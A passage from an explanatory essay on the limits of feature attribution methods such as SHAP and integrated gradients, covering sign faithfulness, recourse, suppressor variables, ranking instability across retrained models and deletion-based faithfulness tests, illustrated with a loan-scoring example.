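The phrase "not bad" shows the difficulty. In the earlier sentiment model, "not" alone scores −1, "bad" alone scores −3, and the phrase scores +1. A graph could have "not" attack "bad", but an attack can at most reduce the strength of "bad" to zero, so the phrase would score no higher than "not" alone. Reaching +1 requires another argument that represents the whole phrase, as a hidden unit can. The exclusive-or needs extra arguments for the same reason.

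Proponents have several answers. Albini and colleagues build a new graph for each input, so a word can support a class in one article and attack it in another. They also give a word a separate argument for each filter it influences, so it can help through one filter and hurt through another. Some proponents also add new kinds of arrow. The survey by Čyras and colleagues describes a "neutralising" relation that pushes an argument towards a neutral strength, and Albini and colleagues use "critical support" for an influence that a unit needs to stay on.

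These additions carry information because they record the route by which a feature acts. But that information comes from the network's internals, so a diagram of the same units with plus and minus signs would also contain it. None of the experiments compares the two formats.

A richer graph doesn't settle the sign of a feature's overall effect either. Kampik and colleagues accept this. They think it is too much to expect a sign to hold for changes of every size in graphs where an argument's influence can reverse, and they advise choosing a contribution function that suits the question.

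## Whether the sign predicts the effect of changing an input

The loan applicant's four open accounts have an attribution of +6 against a baseline of no accounts and no missed payments. A reader might conclude that opening another account would help. But the slope for accounts is −3, and running the formula on a few altered applicants shows that another account would hurt:

| Change to the applicant | New score | Effect |
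|---|---|---|
| One more account | 0 | −4 |
| One account fewer | 6 | +2 |
| No accounts | 0 | −4 |
| One more missed payment | 0 | −4 |
| No missed payment | 8 | +4 |

The plus sign predicts the right direction for removing all the accounts but the wrong direction for adding or removing a single account. The missed payment's attribution of −2 predicts the right direction for both changes to missed payments, because an extra missed payment never raises anyone's score. Directional faithfulness is agreement between the sign of an attribution and the measured direction of an intervention's effect.

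A feature's sign is reliable if the feature can only push the score one way, but an analyst who already knows this doesn't need an attribution to find the direction. The hard cases are models where a feature's effect can reverse, as it does for the accounts.

### What the impossibility theorem assumes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, asked whether any way of reading attributions can reliably recover how a model behaves near an input. Their theorem has three premises:

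1. The method satisfies completeness and linearity (attributions add when models are added). Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify, although the proof covers SHAP only with independent replacement and not with conditioning.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to include some that behave one way near the input and another way further off. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
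3. The baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood that the reader is asking about. For a question about three to five accounts, a baseline of zero accounts lies outside.

The conclusion is about tests. A test is any rule for using the attributions to answer a yes-or-no question about the model near the input, such as "say yes if the accounts have a positive attribution". Someone who ignores the attributions and says yes with probability q will be right with probability q when the true answer is yes and 1 − q when it is no, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no test based on the attributions alone can guarantee a higher total.

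### Different slopes with the same attribution

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have identical attributions. In a one-feature version, suppose that a score depends only on the number of accounts, the baseline is zero accounts and the input is four. Choose any slope c. Let the score change linearly from 0 at zero accounts to 6 − c at three accounts, and then by c for each additional account.

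At four accounts the score is 6, so every complete method assigns the accounts +6, whatever c is. With c = 1.5, the model is a straight line and a fifth account adds 1.5 points. With c = −3, the score rises to 9 at three accounts and then falls, so a fifth account lowers the score by 3 points.

A test that uses only the attribution receives +6 in both cases, so it must return "yes, another account would help" with the same probability, q, in both. It is then right with probability q about the straight line and 1 − q about the bent one, so it does no better than the person who ignored the attributions.

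The problem remains with more features. If a model is a sum of nonlinear terms, one per feature, integrated gradients and SHAP both give each feature the change in its own term. These terms can be chosen so that any set of attributions occurs with any set of slopes. An attribution's sign therefore doesn't guarantee the sign of the slope, even if the attribution is large or the other features' attributions are known.

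The third premise matters because the output needs room to bend between the baseline and the input. If we compare the applicant with someone who has 3.9 accounts and the same missed payment, the accounts contribute 4 − 4.29 = −0.29. That is −2.9 per account, close to the slope of −3. An analyst who wants contributions that predict small changes can use a baseline this close to the input, but the result is little more than a slope. Baselines such as a black image or the training data are usually much further from the input.

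### How often the sign is wrong

A theorem about guarantees doesn't show how often a reader would go wrong in practice. For a simple family of polynomial models, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

A quadratic model shows how such error rates come about and how much they depend on the input's value. Let the score be αx + βx², with α and β drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, and suppose x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the baseline cases. At x = 1, the attribution is α + β − β = α and the slope is α + 2β, and these have opposite signs 35% of the time. At x = 2, the attribution is 2α + 3β and the slope is α + 4β, and these have opposite signs only 11% of the time.

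Whether the sign predicts the effect also depends on the data. In an example from *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), the model is x₁ − x₂² and a person has x₂ = 4, so the slope for x₂ is −8. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the data, its Shapley value is 13 − 16 = −3. If the range is 2 to 8, the value becomes 28 − 16 = +12, although the model, the person and the slope are unchanged.

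Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict if changing a feature would help move the output in the desired direction (recourse), and to detect if the output depended on something it should ignore (spurious features). SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance. On the tabular datasets, simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did better.

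### How much the theorem counts against attributions

The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that for any given test, some pair of models will defeat it, but a lender's actual model might resemble neither. Training could also produce models whose behaviour near an input is usually similar to their behaviour further away. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't rule out the structure of trained models helping in this way.

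Their experiments suggest that the sign doesn't reliably predict the effect of changing an input. But in Higgs and colleagues' comparison on the Lorenz equations, signs of one kind matched a reference of another kind much more often than chance would predict. The rate of agreement seems to vary too much between models for a general figure to be useful. If a model has usable slopes, an analyst can measure its rate by computing attributions and slopes for a few hundred inputs and counting how often the signs agree.

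Another defence is that nobody designed SHAP to answer this question. That is correct, and +6 is the right answer when the question is how the applicant's accounts compare with having none. On this view, the theorem is an objection to a use of attributions rather than to the methods. But the use is common, and even careful researchers describe attributions in ways that encourage it. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) lists as a property of attributions that changing a feature with a score of zero can't change the prediction. The regression tree from Létoffé and colleagues is a counterexample for Shapley values, since the only feature that could change the output on its own had a Shapley value of zero.

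*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) applies a stricter standard. It calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could plausibly have produced it. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general, and even gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general. Slopes are still better than contributions for predicting the effect of a small change, because a nonzero slope gives the direction of the effect if the change is small enough. But the slope doesn't show how small the change has to be. For the loan applicant, the slope correctly predicts that one more account lowers the score, but another model with the same slope could turn upwards again just beyond four accounts.

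### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out:

1. State the question in terms of the model's outputs, for example whether adding one or two accounts would raise the score.
2. Generate altered inputs that cover the changes in question.
3. Run the model on them and count how often the answer is yes.

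In their example with ten features, this takes about 20,000 evaluations of the model, fewer than the 1,024 × 100 = 102,400 needed for exact Shapley values with ten features and 100 reference rows. But the computation their procedure needs grows exponentially with the number of features, so it would be infeasible for all the pixels of a photograph at once.

Many practical questions are narrower. The table at the start of this section needed five evaluations because each row changes one feature by a specified amount. The general procedure takes a lot of computation because it explores every combination of changes, which is necessary only if the features may change together and interact.

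### Recourse for people refused credit

One purpose of the explanations lenders must give is recourse, which is a change to an input that moves the model's output in the direction a person wants. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send anyone they refuse a list of the "principal reasons". According to Cheon and colleagues, companies typically choose the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores as these reasons.

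They call the resulting problem "reasons without recourse". In one of their examples, a tree-based model denies credit to a person from a public dataset. The four features with the largest SHAP scores include age, which nobody can change, and credit utilisation, which the person could change but not in a way that would reverse the decision. None of the four offers a way to get approved, but monthly income and having multiple credit lines both do.

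Sometimes an applicant can do nothing to reverse a refusal. Cheon and colleagues give a small dataset on which the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over and approves younger people only if they have at least $60,000 in savings. Suppose we compare a refused applicant over 60 who has little saved with a younger, approved applicant who has the savings. Either difference alone would cause a refusal, so age and savings each have a Shapley value of −1/2. A letter based on these values would suggest saving more, which would not change the decision.

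Their alternative, the responsiveness score, is the share of possible changes to a single feature that lead to the desired decision. It leaves out impossible changes, such as becoming younger, and can include knock-on effects, such as getting older while building up a longer account history.

Suppose the loan applicant's lender approves scores of 6 or more, and people can have zero to six accounts. With one missed payment, the scores for zero to six accounts are 0, 4, 6, 6, 4, 0 and −6. Two of the six possible changes lead to approval, so the accounts have a responsiveness of 1/3. The applicant can't erase the missed payment, so the missed payment has a responsiveness of 0. A letter that listed only negative attributions would include the missed payment and leave out the accounts, even though closing one account would get the applicant approved.

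But a responsiveness score has no sign, so an applicant who learns only that their number of accounts is responsive can't tell whether to open an account or close one. Cheon and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations also don't specify how much to change a feature. If every feature has a score of zero, either the person can't change the decision or they have to change several features together. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and alerting regulators or developers in the first case, and adding a warning in the second.

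### Recourse and sudden jumps

A method designed for recourse from the start could use signs to say which way to move each feature. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that such a method would have a different drawback. They require two properties:

- Recourse sensitivity: if a person can get a good enough result by changing their features within some limit, the attributions point towards such a change. If several directions work, any of them will do, and the sizes of the attributions don't matter.
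- Continuity: a small enough change in the input changes the attributions only slightly, so nearly identical people don't get very different advice.

They prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method has both properties. The theorem does not require completeness or linearity, so it also applies to methods that nobody has invented yet.

The model f(x) = x² illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose that people can change x by at most 2 and want to raise the output by at least 1. Someone at x = −1 has to move left, because moving right takes them no further than x = 1, where the output is the same. Their attribution must therefore be negative. By the same reasoning, the attribution at x = 1 must be positive. A continuous attribution must then be zero somewhere between these two points. But everyone between them can also raise the output by at least 1, and an attribution of zero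 doesn't show which way to move. SmoothGrad's attribution for this model is 2x, which fails at x = 0.

A website that kept rejecting Van Erven's photograph for a new Dutch railway card inspired a more realistic example. The researchers wrote a model that accepts a picture if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and of the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods correctly indicated how to increase the contrast. For another, they gave zero for every pixel, which in this model happens when the person and the background are equally bright. SHAP gave all the pixels a tiny negative value, and a version of LIME gave them all a large positive one. Darkening the background would have helped get this picture accepted, but none of these attributions showed that, and brightening or darkening the whole picture doesn't change the contrast.

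Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority over continuity, which seems right for someone who needs a loan. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input with the desired result, so it provides recourse whenever any is available. However, it can change abruptly where two such inputs are equally close, and people on either side of that point would then get different advice. Another option is to report every direction that works. At x = 0 in the quadratic example, the explanation would be that either an increase or a decrease is enough.

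The conflict doesn't arise if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. There is then always a single nearest solution, and it changes continuously with the input. The loan example meets this condition when missed payments are fixed at one, since every value from two to three accounts gives a score of at least 6. The nearest solution for the applicant is three accounts, so this method would give the accounts an attribution of −1, which is better for this purpose than +6.

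### Internal features of language models

Researchers also use attributions to decide which features inside a language model to alter. They often extract these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's activations as a long list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each number represents something that a person can recognise. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions for such features in GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters:

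1. Run GPT-2 on sentences from film reviews and extract 32,768 features from layer 7.
2. Train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts from these features whether a sentence is positive. One probe was linear and another was a small neural network.
3. Attribute the probe's score to the features, and average each feature's signed attributions over 2,000 sentences.
4. Increase one feature at a time inside GPT-2, which is called steering, and measure the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

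The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the effects of steering for 116 features. The "size" column excludes signs, and the "direction" column includes them. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three attribution methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
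| Neural probe, SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural probe, integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural probe, gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The attributions were weakly related to the size of the effects and had no detectable relation to their direction. The linear probe's weights did predict direction. These weights are slopes, which are the natural predictor because steering changes a feature from its current value.

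Averaging probably explains much of the failure to predict direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 test sentences and in 100 baseline sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is almost random. Multiplying the weight by this difference removes the information about direction. As in the linear models at the start, signed attributions tend to cancel out when they are averaged over data similar to the baseline.

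Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared attributions for 100 individual sentences with the effects of setting features to zero. Among the features active in each sentence, that sentence's own attributions had average directional correlations of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one. The averaged attributions had correlations of −0.31 and −0.44, and did worse than the individual ones in about nine sentences out of ten. The gap is large mainly because the averaged attributions tended to predict the wrong direction, while the individual ones had correlations only slightly above zero. The individual attributions were no better at predicting the size of effects, and for the neural probe the averaged ones were significantly better.

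In another test, they edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change in sentiment. When they appended a short clause containing a sentiment word, SHAP ranked a feature that the edit had affected above an unaffected one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each too slightly to detect.

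The study covers one small model, one layer and one task. Its attributions explain the probe, but the effects were measured on GPT-2's output, so an attribution could describe the probe perfectly and still fail the test. The measure of sentiment moved in the expected direction for only 70 to 77% of the edited sentences. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the steering test with ten random samples of 20 features, no correlation remained statistically significant after correction across all the samples.

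*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports much better agreement in a study of four models. Its attribution is a first-order estimate of the effect of steering, so it behaves like a slope. For every pair tested, the attribution was closer than the probe's weight to the measured effect of a small amount of steering. When the steering was as strong as each feature's highest observed activation, the attribution still had the right sign for nearly all pairs.

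The two studies are compatible because they test different kinds of attribution. A slope of the steered output should predict the effect of gentle steering, but it also kept the right sign when the steering was much stronger. Similarly, ContextCite predicts the effects of removing sentences well on the larger Llama 3 8B because its weights come from a regression on random removals.

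## Drawing conclusions about the world from attributions

An attribution can correctly predict how a model responds to a changed input and still mislead a reader about the world. A doctor may want to know whether age is a sign of a disease, or a manager what makes customers leave. But attributions describe the model, and an accurate model can rely on a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome.

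### Suppressor variables

Suppose that we want to measure a signal, but our sensor also picks up noise. A second sensor picks up only the noise. In one measurement, the signal is 2 and the noise is 3:

feature 1 = signal + noise = 2 + 3 = 5

feature 2 = noise = 3

The best model subtracts feature 2 from feature 1, which gives exactly the signal, 5 − 3 = 2. Because the model is linear, feature 1 gets an attribution of +5 and feature 2 gets −3 against a baseline of zero. Yet on its own, feature 2 carries no information about the signal. It is a suppressor variable, which means that the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature.

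The sign of feature 2's attribution depends on the noise, not the outcome. If the signal is again 2 but the noise is −3, the readings are −1 and −3, and the attributions become −1 and +3. Both signs have reversed, although the outcome is the same. Even feature 1, which carries the signal, now has a negative attribution for a positive outcome.

Stefan Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014, using simple linear models. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model predicts the disease better if it compares each patient's pressure with the norm for their age. If normal pressure rises with age, the model lowers its score for older patients to correct for this. Their age then gets a negative attribution, and a reader might wrongly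 conclude that old age protects against the disease.

### Which methods give a suppressor a score

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a more general version of the sensor example. The outcome is −1 or +1, feature 1 is the outcome plus noise, and feature 2 is noise that correlates with the noise in feature 1 but need not equal it. The best classifier is linear, and its weights have the ratio

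w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation between the two noises and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor has slightly more weight than the only informative feature. If the correlation is negative, the suppressor's weight is positive.

| Method | Score for the suppressor |
|---|---|
| Gradient, integrated gradients, LIME | not zero |
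| SHAP, with independent replacement or conditioning | not zero |
| Counterfactual explanations | not zero (the nearest counterfactual changes it) |
| Partial dependence plots (the average output as one feature varies) | not zero |
| Permutation importance and pixel flipping (the loss of accuracy when a feature is shuffled or removed) | not zero |
| Pattern (the covariance of a feature with the model's output) | zero |
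| PatternAttribution (a feature's weight times its pattern) | zero |
| M-plots (the average output among cases with the same value of a feature) | zero |
| FIRM (how much that average varies) | zero |
| Shapley values of R², calculated from one full model | zero |

Wilming and colleagues credit the zeros to the use of training-data statistics, including the correlations between features. The Pattern method, for instance, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the sensor example, the output is the signal, which doesn't vary with the noise, so its covariance with feature 2 is zero.

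Methods that use the data can still give a suppressor a nonzero attribution, as conditional Shapley values do. Suppose that the signal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and the same variance. If we know only that feature 1 is 5, we expect an output of 2.5, because on average half the reading is noise. If we know only feature 2, we expect 0, and if we know both, the output is 2. The Shapley values are then +2.25 for feature 1 and −0.25 for feature 2, the suppressor, whose attribution was −3 without conditioning.

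The result for R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains, similarly depends on whether the analyst fits a new model to each combination of features. Feature 1 alone explains half the variance of the signal, feature 2 alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it. Refitting therefore gives feature 2 a Shapley value of (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4. The value is zero only if the analyst calculates every share from the full model, by multiplying each feature's weight by its correlation with the outcome.

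### Whether −3 is a mistake

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, distinguish two meanings of "important". A feature can influence the model's decision, or it can be statistically related to the outcome. Feature 2 is important only in the first sense. They argue that a method should mark a feature as important only if it is also related to the outcome. When they tested common methods on synthetic images with known suppressors, most failed to distinguish the suppressors from the pixels that carried information.

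Haufe and colleagues call this requirement the statistical association property. A method has the property if a non-zero attribution always indicates that the feature, taken by itself, is associated with the outcome. They argue that people need this property for most uses of attributions, such as checking a model against expert knowledge, discovering new associations or deciding where to intervene. A doctor who sees that a model relies on age to predict a disease unrelated to age may reject the model even though it works well.

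Haufe and colleagues also complain more broadly that researchers design attribution algorithms without first stating what problem the algorithms should solve. For example, LIME's inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as important by definition. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know, turn that into a formal requirement, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers.

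The opposing view is that −3 is the correct attribution, because the model does use feature 2. If we replace feature 2's reading with zero and leave feature 1 alone, the output rises from 2 to 5. Janzing and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue for independent replacement in SHAP. On this view, the reader is mistaken in treating a fact about the model as a fact about the outcome.

But it is not entirely clear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If the noise rises by 1, both sensors' readings rise by 1 and the output stays the same. The model responds to a change in feature 2 but not to a change in the noise that feature 2 measures. Haufe and colleagues point out that this matters for discrimination. A hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex might favour one sex, or it might be correcting another measure for an irrelevant difference between the sexes. An auditor can't distinguish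 these cases from the attribution alone and also has to examine the data.

The association property also has a drawback. Suppose the outcome is the exclusive-or of two independent, fair coin flips. Neither flip alone is associated with the outcome, although together they determine it. A method with the property would have to give both flips an attribution of zero. This is awkward for the property's proponents, because one of the uses Haufe and colleagues discuss is finding genes that cause a disease only through their interactions.

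Pattern can also credit a feature that the model ignores. Like conditional Shapley values, it gives an exact copy of a feature as much credit as the original, even if the model uses only the original.

The two sides agree on the calculations but disagree about which question an explanation should answer, and −3 is a correct answer to a question about the model. But blaming readers for drawing conclusions about the world is less convincing when a method's inventors encourage them to do so. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that doctors could use LIME's list of symptoms for and against flu to decide whether to trust a prediction, which invites them to compare the list with what they know about flu.

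### From prediction to causation

A feature's association with the outcome can mislead readers about causes. The SHAP library's documentation includes a warning about this, with a simulated example in which a model predicts whether customers will renew a software subscription. In the SHAP values, reporting more bugs is associated with a higher predicted chance of renewal, and larger discounts with a lower one. A manager who read these signs as causal effects would stop offering discounts and leave bugs unfixed.

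In the simulation, bugs actually make customers less likely to renew, and discounts make them more likely to. The signs are misleading because the data have no column for how much each customer needs the product. Customers who need it most report more bugs, get smaller discounts and usually renew anyway.

Some invented numbers show how the sign reverses. Suppose that customers who need the product report four bugs each and other customers report one. Each bug lowers the chance of renewal by 5 percentage points, from 100% for those who need the product and from 60% for the rest. The groups then renew at rates of 80% and 55%. A model trained only on the bug reports associates three more reports with a 25-point higher chance of renewal. The model predicts each group's renewal rate correctly, and the positive attribution describes the model correctly, but causing more bugs would still lose customers.

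Advertising in the same example has no effect on renewals, yet it gets substantial SHAP values because it correlates with how much customers use the product and how recently they upgraded. The data include both features, so double machine learning can correct the error, as the documentation shows. This technique subtracts the part of advertising and the part of renewals that the other features predict, then measures how the remainders are related. It can't correct for customers' need for the product, which nobody recorded, but an experiment that assigned discounts at random could reveal their true effect.

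Recourse has the same limitation. Closing one account would raise the loan applicant's score, but the formula doesn't show that it would make the applicant more likely to repay. Haufe and colleagues give a similar example, in which treating a symptom may change the model's prediction without affecting the disease that causes it.

### How business researchers use attributions

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. Of these, 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data, for example by concluding which smartphone features customers prefer. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest. People and a language model both classified the papers, and the researchers settled the disagreements.

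To find out how often such conclusions would be right, they simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, one for every combination of three levels of four properties: the number of features, the strength of their correlations, the number of squared terms and the number of interactions. For each dataset, they trained several kinds of model, chose the best one and compared its explanations with the formula that had generated the outcomes.

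In their test of direction, SHAP passes if a feature's attribution and the true outcome both rise or both fall when the feature changes, whatever the attribution's sign. For the loan applicant, adding a fifth account lowers the attribution of open accounts from +6 to +2.5 and the score from 4 to 0, so SHAP would pass even though both attributions are positive. For LIME, the test uses the sign of the coefficient and a small change in the feature.

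The test of strength ranks the features by average absolute attribution, once for the trained model and once for the true formula, using the same attribution method, and compares the two rankings. It therefore measures how far the model's explanation differs from the formula's, and assumes that SHAP or LIME would rank the features correctly if the model were perfect.

Both methods did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME on direction. But the results varied widely between datasets. In the worst cases, LIME got the direction right only about half the time, no better than guessing, and the correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one fell to about 0.5. An analyst with real data has no true formula to compare with, so they can't easily tell whether the attributions are accurate.

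Higher model accuracy helped but was not sufficient. An increase of 5 percentage points in a model's test accuracy was associated with an average increase of 0.104 in SHAP's direction score, which ranges from 0 to 1. Correlation between features did more harm than any other property of the data. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers can use SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses but should test those hypotheses by other means.

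Real data may be harder than these simulations, because the simulated features generated the outcome and the model saw all of them, so there was no hidden cause like the customers' need for the product. The standard is also more lenient than the association property. If the true formula is feature 1 minus feature 2, a negative direction for feature 2 counts as correct even if feature 2 is a suppressor.

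### Why rankings change when a model is retrained

When two features carry almost the same information, the data can't show which of them a model should use. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the outcome is twice their common value. The four models below then make identical predictions. The attributions are for an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0).

| Model | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
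|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | +2 | 0 |
| 2x₂ | 0 | +2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | +1 | +1 |
| 3x₁ − x₂ | +3 | −1 |

The ranking of the features and the sign for x₂ both change from model to model. If the correlation is high but not perfect, the models' predictions differ slightly, and a little noise in the training data can determine which model looks best. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models are equally accurate.

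Wang and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of one another. A feature's rank typically varied by about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20. But in one dataset with 20 features, one model ranked a feature first and another ranked it eleventh.

Retraining on the same data can also change the ranking, because many training procedures involve random choices. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint, explains how this happens in gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. If the first tree splits on x₁, it removes most of the error that x₂ could also have removed, so later trees gain less by splitting on x₂. With a different random seed, x₂ might come first and get most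 of the splits.

In theory, the feature chosen first should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other, where ρ is the correlation between the two. For ρ = 0.9, this ratio is 5.3. The measured ratios were much lower, 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. In a random forest, by contrast, the trees don't depend on one another, so the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

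### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking of features can't always meet three requirements:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of attributions that add up.)

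The proof assumes that for some pair of features, A and B, training can produce one model that gives more importance to A and another that gives more to B. If a ranking is complete, it has to put one feature higher, say A. If it is also stable, it puts A higher for both models. But the second model gives more importance to B, so the ranking isn't faithful.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption, since a single ranking can't match two models that disagree. Caraker and colleagues say they deliberately kept the proof simple. The result's practical importance therefore depends on how often good models disagree. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they consider this an underestimate because their survey had little statistical power. In the abstract, they describe the 68% as "attribution instability", but in the introduction they say that the most important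 feature changed, which is a stronger claim.

They also describe the ranking of two correlated features as a coin flip. This is true if the features are interchangeable, so that training is equally likely to favour either one. For one pair in a breast cancer dataset, the order differed between models 48% of the time. But in their tests on synthetic data, the order differed only 16% to 19% of the time, even when the features had correlations as high as 0.9.

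Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. This is good evidence that the theorems follow from the assumptions, but it doesn't verify the survey or the experiments, or show that trained models satisfy the assumptions. For instance, the formula for gradient boosting comes from assumed split counts, and the ratios measured in the experiments were much smaller than it predicts.

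The theorem concerns rankings by a measure that is never negative, such as the average absolute SHAP value, so it doesn't cover signs directly. But its argument also applies to signs. In the table of four models, x₂ has a positive attribution in two models and a negative one in another, so no single sign for x₂ can be faithful to all of them.

### Averaging over models

The preprint's remedy, DASH, doesn't require every pair of features to be ranked. An analyst trains the model many times with different random seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in every model, and averages these values across the models. Interchangeable features end up with nearly equal scores, and the analyst reports a tie if a statistical test can't distinguish them. With 25 models, the order of correlated features in the synthetic data differed between repetitions only 3% to 4% of the time.

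The number of models needed depends on how close the features are in importance. Caraker and colleagues calculate that keeping the error rate at 5% takes about 2.71 · s²/D² models, where D is the true difference in importance between two features and s is the standard deviation of that difference across models. When D equals s, three models are enough. For the closest pair of features in the breast cancer data, the formula gives about 120.

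Averaged attributions describe a group of models rather than any one of them. A refused loan applicant wants to know how the lender's model reached its decision, and an average over 25 models includes 24 that had no part in it. The average is more useful to a researcher who wants to learn about borrowers in general, because the quirks of any one model come from chance in training. DASH also discards signs, because it averages absolute values. An analyst who needs signs could average the signed attributions for each case instead.

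Wang and colleagues averaged the attributions of the ten best models. This improved SHAP's direction scores, but some datasets still had poor results. They found it more useful to check how much the models' explanations agreed. On datasets where equally accurate models ranked the features similarly, the explanations tended to be closer to the truth, especially for rankings. Agreement between the models' predictions was much less informative.

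Averaging attributions across models or checking whether they agree cannot detect a suppressor. In the sensor example, every accurate model must subtract feature 2, so the models agree and the feature's average attribution is still −3.

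## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Averaging over retrained models shows how much an attribution depends on chance, but not whether it describes any of those models correctly. An attribution's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model does, which is different from its plausibility, or how right it looks to people. The ERASER benchmark (DeYoung and colleagues, 2020) separates the two. It treats plausibility as agreement with the passages that human annotators chose (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, 2026).

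An attribution can be faithful without looking sensible, or the reverse. One classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A heatmap that highlights the snow is faithful, although snow is a bad reason to see a wolf. A heatmap that highlights the animal's face would look sensible but be unfaithful. People's preferences therefore can't show which heatmap is faithful, and nobody has a list of correct attributions for a large network. Researchers instead change the input or the model and check whether the result fits the attributions.

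### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces features with their baseline values one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and records the score after each step. If the features with the highest attributions matter most to the score, it falls quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the features in the same order, so a larger area is better.

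For the loan applicant, deleting the accounts first takes the score from 4 to 0, where it stays. Deleting the missed payment first takes it from 4 to 8 and then to 0. Joined by straight lines, the first curve has an average height of 1 and the second an average height of 5. Which curve a method gets depends on whether the analyst ranks negative attributions last or ranks all attributions by absolute size:

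| Method | Accounts | Missed payment | Deleted first, by signed value | Deleted first, by absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, integrated gradients | +6 | −2 | accounts | accounts |
| Slopes | −3 | −4 | accounts | missed payment |
| Gradient times input | −12 | −4 | missed payment | accounts |

Under either convention, a method that gives the accounts a negative attribution ties with one that gives them +6. The test uses only the order of the features, so it can't confirm the signs. A direct way to check them is to delete just the features with negative attributions and see whether the score rises. Deleting the missed payment raises the score to 8, so its negative attribution passes, but deleting the accounts lowers the score to 0, so their −12 fails.

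Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the measures in ERASER, apply the same idea to a selected set of features R:

comprehensiveness = f(input) − f(input without R)

sufficiency = f(input) − f(R only)

A good selection has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. If R contains only the accounts, comprehensiveness is 4 − 0 = 4 and sufficiency is 4 − 8 = −4. Sufficiency is negative because the features outside R were lowering the score. This information about sign is usually lost when methods are ranked.

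Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ran versions of these two tests on Llama 3.1 8B, replacing token embeddings with zeros. The score was the average probability after keeping only the top tokens minus the average after deleting them. Results for one method, DePass, depended heavily on the text. It scored 59 on questions about a passage but −16 on film reviews, where random attributions scored 1.5.

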